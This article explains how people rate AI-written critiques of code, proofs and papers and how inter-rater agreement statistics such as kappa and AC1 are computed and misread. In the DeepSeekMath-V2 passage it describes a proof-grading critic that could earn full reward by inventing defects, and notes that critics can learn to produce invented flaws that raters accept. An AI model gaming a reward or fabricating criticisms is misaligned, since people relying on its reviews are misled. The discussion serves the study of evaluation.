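# How Reliably Humans Judge AI-Written Critiques

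## What people judge when they rate a critique

A critique is a text that claims one or more flaws in a piece of work, such as a program, a mathematical proof, a summary or a scientific paper. Language models now write critiques in large numbers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the artificial intelligence conference AAAI-26 attached an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. Developers who want to know whether such critiques are good usually ask people, called raters, to judge them.

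*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studies CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticise code. The paper illustrates the job of rating a critique with a Python example. A user wants a function that makes a list of n lists, and ChatGPT answers with `return [ [] for _ in range(n) ]`, which builds a new empty list n times. A contractor whom OpenAI pays to label data changes the line to `return [ [] ] * n`. The result looks the same when printed, but it now holds n references to a single empty list, so anything a program adds to one of the lists appears in all of them.

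In the illustration, one critique is that the altered line creates multiple references to the same list. Another is that the function's name, `n_lists`, is not very descriptive. Both are defensible, but the first is plainly better because acting on it removes a bug that could silently corrupt data. The second is a nitpick, a criticism that is true but too minor to matter, and acting on it would improve the name but leave the bug in place.

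The illustration contains another problem. Next to `n_lists` is a function called `reverse_list`, which returns `input_list[:-1:]`. That expression drops the last element instead of reversing the list. This may just be a mistake made in drawing the figure, but none of the comments printed there in full mentions it. A rater who knows about the altered line can see at once that the better critique found it, but may never notice that the same critique missed the error in `reverse_list`.

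### Three questions in one rating

A rater has to judge whether each claimed flaw is real, whether it matters, and whether the critique left out anything serious. These criteria are usually called correctness, significance and comprehensiveness, and they require different kinds of work.

A rater can check whether a critique is correct by looking at the part of the text it points to. For the list bug, this means reading one line of code and running a very short test. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists check 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism counted as correct if the issue exists in the paper and the reviewer stated it clearly. The scientists rated significance only for correct criticisms, which is sensible because nobody can say how much an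 invented flaw matters. The three levels of significance ran from insightful concerns down to remarks better removed from the review. For criticisms that were at least marginally significant, the scientists also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

Significance depends on what the work is for, and people who agree that a flaw is real can still disagree about how significant it is. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 to find objective mistakes in published AI papers, then reviewed 316 of its claims by hand and confirmed 263. They counted a mistake as "substantive" if it could change some of the results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader. Of the confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but both marked only 62 of the same ones.

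Raters can't judge comprehensiveness from the critique alone, however carefully they read it, because they need to know about flaws it leaves out. They must either find those flaws unaided or get them from somebody else. Bianchi and colleagues went through 316 claims to measure how often the checker's claims were correct, but this didn't show which errors it had missed. To test that, they planted 90 mistakes in 15 altered copies of five papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them. That figure covers only the planted mistakes, and the originals may have had others. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to see what AI reviewers miss, but did not measure false positives. Measuring missed errors and measuring false positives require different set-ups, so a study can easily do only one.

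Some rating schemes deliberately leave out comprehensiveness. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked mathematical experts to score critiques of proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1. A critique gets 0 if all the defects it claims are unfounded, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if they all hold up and the wording and final grade fit them. A critique that finds nothing wrong with a proof full of obvious errors can therefore get full marks. This is more reasonable than it seems, because a separate part of the training (described below) penalises wrong grades. But a high score on this scale means only that the critique invented no defects, and it may still have missed some.

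### Four outcomes for one criticism

For a single criticism, correctness leaves four possibilities.

| | The rater accepts the criticism | The rater rejects the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| **The flaw is real** | The critic gets credit for a real find | The rater dismisses a real flaw, which may then stay in the work |
| **The flaw is invented** | False acceptance: the critic gets credit for a flaw that does not exist | The rater catches the critic's mistake |

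Filling in this table requires a way to determine whether a flaw is real without relying on the rater under study. Planting a flaw provides one, but only for criticisms of that flaw. If a critique of the altered code criticizes a different line, someone still has to check whether that criticism is correct. The table also leaves out real flaws that the critique never mentions, because there is no criticism to accept or reject.

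The errors do not cost the same. For code review, Trębacz and colleagues write the value of a comment as the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage from a false alarm. With p for the chance of being correct, S for the saving, V for the checking and F for the false alarm, a comment is worth showing when

pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0, or equivalently p > (V + F) / (S + F).

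If catching a bug saves ten hours, checking a comment takes one, and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another two, then a comment is worth showing once its chance of being right passes 25%. For a complaint about a function's name, which might save half an hour, the threshold is 120%, so even certainty isn't enough. That is why a nitpick can be worse than no comment even when it is true, and why a rater who only asks whether criticisms are correct will overrate a critique full of nitpicks.

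### How CriticGPT's raters worked

McAleese and colleagues started from Python that ChatGPT had written for real tasks. A contractor edited an answer to add a subtle bug, then explained the bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor then ran an AI critic on the altered code and had to make the bug trickier if the critic spotted it. The bug was supposed to escape the critic in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this. In the illustration, the critic misses the list bug and criticizes the name `n_lists` instead, so the contractor may submit the bug.

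The written explanation then became the reference flaw, a known flaw that the rater sees alongside the critiques. For part of the comprehensiveness question, the rater can compare two descriptions instead of searching for flaws. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs because contractors may otherwise struggle to validate obscure claims or to spot important issues that a critique missed, because style affects contractors' preferences, and because many answers contain no severe flaw to find. However, planted bugs differ from natural ones. A second test set used bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and an earlier rater had caught, and the planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average than these.

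With the reference flaw in view, contractors filled in this form for each critique, on scales from 1 to 7:

| What the contractor judged | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the critique points out the reference flaw | definitely missed | definitely included |
| Whether it missed any clear and severe problems | missing problems | all problems mentioned |
| Whether it has at least one nitpick | no | yes |
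| Whether it has at least one fake problem | no | yes |
| How concise it is | very wordy | very concise |
| How good it is relative to the others | the worst critique | the best critique |

In every row but the last, 4 means "I'm unsure". Contractors also wrote out their reasons, and a more experienced colleague reviewed a random sample of the tasks.

The scales for nitpicks and fake problems measure how sure the contractor is that a critique contains any, not how many it contains. A 7 for fake problems means the contractor is certain there is at least one, so a critique with one invented bug among five criticisms can get the same mark as a critique with five invented bugs. Contractors also use the form to rate each critique as a whole, so the four outcomes for single criticisms can't be recovered from it. Kim and colleagues' scheme makes that possible for correctness, but it has no item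 for whether a review left out something serious.

### Rating one critique and comparing several

Contractors rated four critiques of the same answer together, without being told where each came from. When OpenAI was collecting training data, three of the critiques came from models and the fourth was a "gold critique" made from the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally preferred a model's. In the evaluations, OpenAI did not let contractors rate their own critiques.

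The trouble with rating a critique on its own is that raters need a shared idea of what, say, a 5 looks like. A strict rater and a lenient one can give the same critique different numbers and agree about everything else. Comparison gets around much of this. If one critique gets a 1 for comprehensiveness and its neighbour gets a 2, the neighbour wins, just as it would with a 5 against a 6. McAleese and colleagues chose the format because people are more consistent within a comparison than across separate tasks. They converted the wins into Elo scores, the system that chess players use, in which the chance that a critique from model A beats one from model B is

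1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. A lead of 100 points works out at a 64% chance of winning.

A comparison doesn't show how good the critiques are in absolute terms. If four critiques all miss the list bug, one of them still ranks first. Separate ratings keep that information but are noisier. At AAAI-26, authors and committee members rated one review at a time on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Biswas and colleagues then compared the average ratings of human and AI reviews on nine criteria. The better format depends on whether the ratings will be used to choose between critics or to decide whether to rely on any of them.

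### What the ratings are for

The obvious use of critique ratings is to score critics. Kim and colleagues, for instance, compared human and AI reviewers by the share of their criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

Ratings are also used to train critics, so raters' mistakes can affect the critiques a model later writes. ChatGPT was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and the training favours the kind they prefer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes CriticGPT's training as similar, except that CriticGPT was given many inputs containing mistakes and had to criticise them. Contractors rated several critiques of each answer. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict how people would rank critiques, and trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored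 highly. If raters regularly accept a certain kind of invented flaw, the reward model can learn to score it highly, and the critic can learn to produce it.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier, simpler version of the same idea. Labellers answered yes or no to whether each critique was valid and helpful. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique objects that the setting is a video game, and the label is yes. The model learned to predict these labels along with its other tasks, and the probability it assigned to "yes" served as a score for new critiques.

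Shao and colleagues show most clearly why a critic's training needs ratings of the critique itself. Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a proof, lists its defects and grades it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded it only for matching the experts' grade of the proof. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the two grades, so a critic could earn full reward on a bad proof by giving it a 0 and inventing the defects. They then trained another model on the experts' scores of critiques and multiplied the old reward by this model's score. Now a critic that gives the right grade but lists only invented defects earns 1 × 0 = 0. A critic that finds no fault with a worthless proof also earns nothing, because its grade is wrong. But a critic that gives a proof a 0 and names one fatal error can still earn full reward even if it misses a second fatal error.

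Lastly, researchers use human judgments to check automatic graders. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test suite for mathematical proofs, an AI grader compares each critique with experts' annotations of the proof to see whether the critique found the first fatal error and whether it claimed errors that the experts did not. The grader's instructions call the human labels "oracle ground truth", meaning they are correct by definition. Kim and colleagues likewise built an automatic benchmark on their scientists' criteria, so others can test new AI reviewers without repeating 469 hours of expert work.

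### Who the raters are

CriticGPT's contractors came from the same pool as ChatGPT's and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Contractors like these are the easiest raters to hire in large numbers, and when they are given a reference flaw, much of their task is to check whether the critique describes it. But McAleese and colleagues noticed that they sometimes lacked knowledge the code required, such as familiarity with a particular library.

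Domain experts are trained in the subject, so they can judge a claim about an unusual method that a contractor would have to take on trust. Kim and colleagues matched 45 scientists to papers by subfield, and most were faculty members or working research scientists. Experts can still have a stake in the result, though. The researchers who confirmed the 263 mistakes for Bianchi and colleagues had also built the checker.

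People whose own work is being criticised know what they meant and what they did, so they can settle some questions of correctness that no outsider could. They also have something at stake. At AAAI-26 the differences between marks for AI and human reviews were larger among authors than among committee members. One possible reason is that the AI reviews came without a score or a recommendation, so authors had less cause to resent them; the survey was also voluntary. Programmers at OpenAI judge critiques of their own work without filling in a form. Trębacz and colleagues found that they changed their code after 52.7% of the automatic reviewer's comments. This measure is easy to collect and comes from people with a reason to care, but it records only that the programmer found the comment worth acting on, and it counts renaming a function the same as repairing a list.

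## How agreement between raters is measured

Researchers who collect ratings of critiques usually have no answer key, so they ask a second person to rate some of the same critiques and count how often the two agree. There are several ways to turn that count into a score, and for the same set of verdicts one common score can be 0.28 and another 0.82. Researchers cite these scores as evidence that their labels are sound, so it matters why the scores differ.

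### A worked case: two scientists for each criticism

Kim and colleagues published enough counts from their study of peer review for readers to recalculate the scores by hand. The study covers 82 papers, with 38 in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences. Of these papers, 73 come from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the researchers took the official first-round reports of up to three human reviewers and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscript. Each model could open the supplementary files and any code that came with the paper, and could raise at most five criticisms. The researchers split the human reports by hand into single criticisms, mostly at bullet points and words like "First" and "Second". This gave 2,960 criticisms in total.

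The 45 scientists who rated the criticisms judged each one on correctness, then significance, then evidence, stopping if it failed a question. They had written guidelines but no training or practice round. The guidelines told them to choose "Not Correct" if they had any slight doubt, including doubt about whether the reviewer had made the point clearly. A "Not Correct" verdict can therefore mean either that the flaw doesn't exist or that the criticism is unclearly worded.

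Averaged over papers, the scientists marked 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, 83.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 81.9% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. The figure was 92.3% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79.1% for the lowest-rated. The same scientists chose the top-rated and lowest-rated reviewers after rating all the criticisms. A scientist who was generous to one reviewer's criticisms was probably more likely to pick that reviewer as the best. This would raise the top human figure and lower the bottom one, while nothing similar affects the three AI figures.

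For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated every criticism independently. That gave 908 criticisms with two sets of verdicts, 568 of them written by humans and 340 by AI models. Kim and colleagues report this agreement:

| Question | Criticisms compared | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
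| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The cascade reduces the number of criticisms from row to row. The second row includes only the 743 criticisms that both scientists called correct, so the 59.9% excludes every criticism they had already disagreed on. Adding up the outcomes the study lists for the whole cascade shows that the two scientists gave identical answers at every step for 448 of the 908 criticisms, or 49%.

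### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items that get the same verdict from both raters. On correctness, both experts accepted 743 criticisms, both rejected 36, and they split over the other 129. These counts leave open which of the two did the rejecting in the 129 split cases. If both experts called the same share of criticisms correct, the 129 divide evenly, which explains the half criticisms in this reconstruction:

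| | Expert B: correct | Expert B: not correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A: correct** | 743 | 64.5 | 807.5 |
| **Expert A: not correct** | 64.5 | 36 | 100.5 |
| **Total** | 807.5 | 100.5 | 908 |

Percent agreement is then (743 + 36) / 908 = 85.8%, as reported. Two raters could come close to this figure without reading anything. Each expert in the table accepts 88.9% of the criticisms. Two people who accepted criticisms at random at that rate would both accept 79.1% of them and both reject 1.2%, so they would agree 80.3% of the time.

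Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement above the chance level and divides it by the most that the raters could have achieved above that level:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, p_e is the agreement expected by chance, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items that each rater accepts. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance predicts. It is negative when they agree less than that. For the experts in the table it works out at

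(0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.28,

which matches the published value. The assumption that both accept the same share makes little difference: if one expert had done all the rejecting in the 129 split cases, kappa would be 0.31.

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* presents this formula alongside a similar one, Scott's pi. Scott's pi calculates chance agreement from the average of the shares the two raters accept, so it equals kappa whenever those shares are the same.

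### Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings and dealt them out again at random. Its main advantage is flexibility. It works for any number of raters and when some ratings are missing, and researchers can make it count a near miss as less serious than a wide one. This would be useful for the significance question above, because percent agreement treats "significant" against "marginally significant" as just as bad as "significant" against "not significant". For two raters and a yes-or-no question, though, alpha is simply Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size. On the correctness counts it comes to 0.28, the same as kappa.

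AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed, has the same outer form as kappa but a different chance term. For two raters and a yes-or-no question it is

AC1 = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average share of items that the two raters accept. The idea behind the chance term is that raters know the answer for some items and toss a coin for the rest. Tossing a coin produces agreement half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which anyone is guessing. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the verdicts divide, as 4π(1 − π). It is 1 when raters accept half the items and falls to 0 when they accept all of them. Half of 4π(1 − π) is the 2π(1 − π) in the formula, which can never exceed 0.5.

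With π at 0.889, the chance term is 0.197 and AC1 is (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82. Kappa's chance term was 0.803. The two terms add up to 1, as they always do when two raters answer a yes-or-no question and accept the same share of items. They are therefore equal only when the raters accept half the items, and the gap between kappa and AC1 grows as the accepted share moves away from half.

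*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025) gives an example with more balanced verdicts. Two obstetricians classified 20 recordings of fetal heart rate and agreed on 17 of them, calling 6 abnormal and 11 normal. Their 85% agreement is almost the same as the scientists' 85.8%, but their kappa is about 0.68 and their AC1 about 0.72, compared with 0.28 and 0.82 for the scientists. The scores differ because the obstetricians called a good share of the recordings abnormal, while almost nine in ten of the scientists' verdicts were "correct".

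The three-level significance scale falls in between. Working backwards from the published scores gives chance agreement of about 0.42 for kappa and 0.28 for AC1. The experts' verdicts were more spread out over the three levels, so kappa (0.31) and AC1 (0.44) are closer together.

The choice of score can also change which pair of raters looks more consistent. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, gives results for four pairs of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder. Matched in the order listed, the scores for one pair were a kappa of 0.600 and an AC1 of 0.840, and those for another were 0.737 and 0.820. The second pair was more consistent than the first by kappa but less consistent by AC1.

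Researchers often translate the scores into words using bands that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026), one rater and a senior colleague agreed on 91.2% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.630 and an AC1 of 0.885, so their agreement is "substantial" or "almost perfect" depending on the formula. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) calls the bands inappropriate for AC1 because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. Kim and colleagues nevertheless use them to describe their AC1 of 0.82 as "almost perfect", while their kappa of 0.28 is only "fair" on the same bands.

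### Which score to believe when rejections are rare

Kim and colleagues made AC1 their main score because their verdicts are so lopsided, which can produce a low kappa despite high agreement. Other researchers also favour AC1 because of this problem, known as the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators judge the quality of 57 randomised trials and used the results to argue for AC1 over kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* (2024) explains that kappa is unfair here because its chance term assumes raters guess every time, which real raters don't do. Two raters may accept most items because they correctly recognise that most deserve it, but this isn't reflected in kappa.

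A calculation supports this objection. Suppose that two experts each judge a criticism correctly 92% of the time, whether it is sound or not, and that they make their mistakes independently. They will agree about 85% of the time, however many of the criticisms are wrong. If half are wrong, their kappa will be about 0.71. If only 4% are wrong, it will be about 0.27, although the experts are as good as before. So a kappa of 0.28 doesn't show that the scientists were guessing. The counts also suggest they weren't, because two people rejecting criticisms at random at the observed rate would both reject the same one about 11 times in 908, and the scientists did so 36 times.

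But one of the main reasons to have experts check critiques is to find the criticisms that are wrong, and on those the experts agreed much less. Specific agreement measures this directly. For the verdict "not correct", with d for the number of joint rejections and s for the number of splits, it is

2d / (2d + s).

Specific agreement on rejection is the chance that, when one expert rejects a criticism, the other does too. From the counts above, it is 72 / 201, or 36%. The same calculation for the verdict "correct" gives 92%. Neither figure depends on which expert rejected the criticism in each of the 129 split cases. The obstetricians reach 80% on the verdict "abnormal", even though their percent agreement is no higher. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* recommends specific agreement when a trait is rare, because the overall percentage then mostly reflects agreement that the trait is absent.

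The figure also differs sharply between human-written and AI-written criticisms. In the following table, the percent agreement, kappa and AC1 are published values. The counts for the two types are calculated from the published percentages and totals, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

| Criticisms | Both accept | Both reject | Split | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "not correct" |
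|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 470 | 11 | 87 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 | 20% |
| AI | 273 | 25 | 42 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 | 54% |
| All | 743 | 36 | 129 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 | 36% |

When one expert rejects a criticism by an AI model, the other agrees about half the time. When one rejects a criticism by a human reviewer, the other agrees only one time in five. These percentages are rough because they are based on 25 and 11 joint rejections. Simple 95% intervals are about 42% to 67% for AI criticisms and 10% to 30% for human ones, and the true uncertainty is larger because the criticisms come from only 27 papers. Still, the gap is not easily explained by chance. From human to AI criticisms, AC1 rises only from 0.81 to 0.84, while kappa rises from "slight" to "moderate".

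A worse problem is that AC1 can be high even when one rater accepts every criticism without reading it. If an expert accepts 88.9% of the criticisms, this rater would agree with the expert 88.9% of the time, more often than the second expert did. The AC1 would be 0.88, higher than the 0.82 between the two real experts, while kappa would be exactly 0. AC1's formula gives a low estimate of guessing when verdicts are lopsided, but accepting everything without reading it also makes verdicts lopsided.

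The evidence question is a more extreme case. The published scores imply that both experts asked for more evidence in only about 8 cases and disagreed in 70, so their specific agreement on that verdict is around 19%. Yet the question's AC1 is 0.86, the highest of the three. *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside peer review, with average specific agreement among clinicians of 0.97 on the absence of a finding but only 0.25 on its presence.

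A better formula is unlikely to settle the matter, since the dispute is about what chance agreement means. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, note that experts disagree on whether estimates of chance agreement should depend on the number of categories, how lopsided the verdicts are or how hard the task is. For rating critiques, the counts themselves are more useful than any of the scores. AC1 is a fair measure of how consistently experts judge a typical criticism from this set. The 36% figure is a better measure of whether they agree on which criticisms to throw out, because AC1 reflects very little of that.

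### What agreement says about accuracy

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the experts were right. If two raters are each right with probability a on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

a² + (1 − a)².

If two raters answer a yes-or-no question, are each right 90% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, they agree 82% of the time (81% when both are right plus 1% when both are wrong). If they always make the same mistakes, they agree 100% of the time, even though each is still right only 90% of the time.

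Disagreement does put a ceiling on accuracy. When two experts split over whether a criticism is correct, one of them must be wrong, provided the question has a right answer. The 129 splits therefore mean that at least 129 of the 1,816 verdicts were mistaken, so the experts' average accuracy can't be above 93%. There is no useful floor, because they could be wrong together on any of the 779 criticisms where they agreed. (For significance even the ceiling is doubtful, since two people can reasonably differ over how much a flaw matters.)

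Assuming that the experts err independently narrows things down less than one might hope. They can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting a sound criticism and accepting a wrong one, and very different mixtures of these produce the same verdicts. The two extreme cases below both reproduce the counts for human and AI criticisms exactly (this is arithmetic, and assumes that both experts are equally skilled):

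| | If experts never reject a sound criticism | If experts never accept a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Human criticisms that are really wrong | 48% | 1% |
| AI criticisms that are really wrong | 25% | 7% |
| Mistakes each expert makes on human criticisms | Accepts 80% of the wrong ones | Rejects 8% of the sound ones |
| Mistakes each expert makes on AI criticisms | Accepts 46% of the wrong ones | Rejects 7% of the sound ones |

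The experts themselves judged 10% of these human criticisms and 14% of these AI criticisms "not correct". In one of the extreme cases the human reviewers are indeed more reliable than the AI models, but in the other they are much less reliable. Neither extreme is likely. It is hard to believe that nearly half of what *Nature*'s reviewers wrote was wrong, and the instruction to reject at any slight doubt must have led to the rejection of some sound criticisms. The truth could be at many points in between, and agreement alone can't show where. This uncertainty also matters for the headline correctness rates, because the AI models trail the top-rated humans by only 6 to 10 points. Random mistakes largely average out over hundreds of criticisms, but a tendency to overlook errors more in one kind of review than in the other doesn't.

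The two experts on a paper may not be independent, because they were matched to the same subfield and may share its blind spots. They could also tell AI reviews from human ones, since every AI criticism came in a fixed layout with a main point, a criterion and quoted evidence, while human criticisms appeared as plain paragraphs. If scientists tend to be suspicious of AI reviews, or impressed by them, two experts will agree more often on AI criticisms without being more accurate.

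Kim and colleagues found shared judgment of this kind when they had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the same 908 criticisms as the scientists. On significance, any two models agreed with each other 85% to 89% of the time, while the models agreed with the human experts 54% to 65% of the time. By any of the scores above, the models agree with each other far more than the scientists do. The models may have found the right standard for significance, or they may only have learned similar habits from similar training. Kim and colleagues write that they have no direct evidence on whether the models' standard is closer to the truth than the human one.

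To find out how agreement relates to error, researchers need a reference to measure error against. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, built one for a video-analysis task by averaging 300 time measurements from three experts. They added known amounts of systematic and random error to create 4,900 simulated raters and see how much error goes with a given level of agreement. This gives an agreement score a concrete meaning that bands like "almost perfect" lack. However, any mistake the three experts shared is also in the reference and counts as correct. Using deliberately planted flaws as the reference avoids this problem.

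## What raises and lowers agreement

Planted flaws also make raters agree more often, at least when raters see a description of the flaws. McAleese and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for four questions on the CriticGPT rating form. Contractors agreed most on whether a critique pointed out the reference flaw. They agreed less on whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained an invented flaw and whether it was comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues show the values only in a chart and don't rank the last three questions.

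### Which judgments raters share

The question about the reference flaw is easy because the contractor only has to decide whether two texts describe the same bug. For example, it is usually clear whether a critique of the `n_lists` code mentions the shared list.

To decide whether a critique contains an invented flaw, a contractor has to check every criticism in it, and one mistake can change the answer. CriticGPT's critiques highlighted four passages on average. Two raters who independently judge 90% of criticisms correctly will agree about a single criticism 82% of the time, as calculated above. But if a critique makes four valid criticisms, each rater has a 66% chance of judging all four correctly, so the two will agree on whether the critique contains an invented flaw only about 55% of the time. Some of the low agreement may therefore come from asking about whole critiques instead of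 single criticisms.

Nitpicks have the same problem, and raters must also decide how minor is too minor. Raters may disagree about comprehensiveness because two people who search the same code for further flaws may find different ones.

Contractors also disagreed often about which of two critiques was better overall. McAleese and colleagues counted how often two contractors who had assessed the same pair of critiques preferred the same one. Agreement was low for poorly rated code from ChatGPT's training data that came without a reference flaw. It was significantly higher for code with planted bugs and a reference flaw.

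The reference flaw may not be the only reason for the higher agreement. Planted bugs are more severe on average than natural ones, so a critique that catches one stands out more. McAleese and colleagues also broke ties at random, so two contractors who both think a pair of critiques is equally good will count as disagreeing half the time. Such ties are probably more common when the code has no severe bug to catch. To isolate the effect of the reference flaw, researchers would need to have people compare the same critiques with and without it.

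Raters can also agree on every fact about two critiques and still prefer different ones. McAleese and colleagues give the example of one critique that correctly describes a serious bug but makes a false claim, and another that raises two quibbles and gets nothing wrong. A programmer who wants the code fixed would probably choose the first, while someone who worries about wasting time on false alarms might choose the second.

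*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) suggests that human experts judge reviews about as inconsistently as they judge papers. Reviewers, authors and senior committee members at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, rated the quality of reviews. The 7,740 participants completed 24,638 evaluations, giving each review an overall mark from 1 to 7 and separate marks on four criteria. The rate of disagreement on review quality was 28% to 32%, similar to the rate for papers. Participants also varied in how they turned the separate marks into an overall mark, about as much as NeurIPS reviewers do when they judge papers, and some were stricter than others.

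Disagreement between raters may also make critics worse. McAleese and colleagues trained some critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code, which had no planted bugs. These critics did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that low agreement between contractors produced a worse reward model. This is plausible, but they measured the critics' performance with GPT-4 instead of human raters and did not test the explanation separately. Unmodified code also contains fewer severe bugs, so the critics may have had less to learn from.

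### Rubrics for peer reviews

Most critiques have no reference flaw, but researchers can still give raters a rubric, a set of written rules for assigning marks. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one rubric worked with new raters. Ebrahimi and colleagues had published ratings of conference reviews on twelve aspects, such as factuality, fairness and politeness, along with overall quality. Kuznetsov and colleagues had two experts in language processing re-rate 30 of these reviews under the original guidelines.

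The experts agreed poorly. Kuznetsov and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.18 for the twelve aspects and 0.46 for overall quality. Even the 0.18 looks too high, because six of the twelve values in their table are negative and the average is almost exactly zero. It comes to 0.18 only if one ignores the minus signs.

The experts agreed more about overall quality than about any single aspect of it, possibly because two people can both think a review is good for different reasons. Agreement on some aspects may also be low because those aspects hardly vary. If nearly all reviews are polite, alpha for politeness can be low for the same reason that the scientists' kappa was.

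Kuznetsov and colleagues then wrote new guidelines with six aspects. Raters now judge how actionable a comment is by whether it states an action directly and whether the authors would know how to carry it out. "You should address the lack of technical novelty in this paper" gets 3 out of 5, because the request is direct but vague. A comment that names relevant baselines missing from the paper gets 4, because the authors must infer the request but will then know exactly what to do. The rater averages these scores over the review's comments on weaknesses and its questions. The new guidelines also replace "comprehensiveness" with "substantiveness", which depends on how many of four topics a review discusses: novelty, methods, evaluation and writing.

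In the following table, the old and new aspects are matched by meaning. Weighted agreement treats near misses as less serious than wide ones.

| Aspect in the old guidelines | Alpha | Aspect in the new guidelines | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.18 | Substantiveness | alpha 0.62 |
| Actionability | 0.25 | Actionability | alpha 0.53 |
| No close match | | Grounding in the paper | alpha 0.49 |
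| Objectivity | 0.08 | Objectivity | weighted agreement 0.99 |
| Clarity and readability | −0.19 | Readability | weighted agreement 0.98 |

The first two rows show a real improvement on these 30 reviews, but the last two rows compare different statistics, so they don't show whether agreement improved. Kuznetsov and colleagues switched to weighted agreement for objectivity, readability and a third aspect, stance, because more than 90% of the marks were the same. Two raters who gave every review the usual mark without reading it would have perfect weighted agreement. The old marks for objectivity may have been just as lopsided, in which case agreement may not have changed.

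The new alphas are probably also somewhat inflated. Kuznetsov and colleagues measured agreement on 30 reviews, but two of the raters had already used those reviews to refine the guidelines they had drafted, labelling them and discussing unclear cases. A third rater came later, trained on three reviews and then labelled the 30, which is a fairer test of the guidelines. Only one person labelled each of the other 70 reviews in the sample, so there is no measure of agreement on reviews that weren't used to refine the guidelines.

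### A codebook and a list of expected claims

Two raters of code-review comments agreed much more closely. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automatic score for such comments and used human ratings to check it. The raters were a graduate student and an undergraduate, both co-authors of the paper, who trained over several weeks. On 100 comments that both rated, alpha was 0.89 for conciseness, 0.85 for comprehensiveness and 0.88 for relevance.

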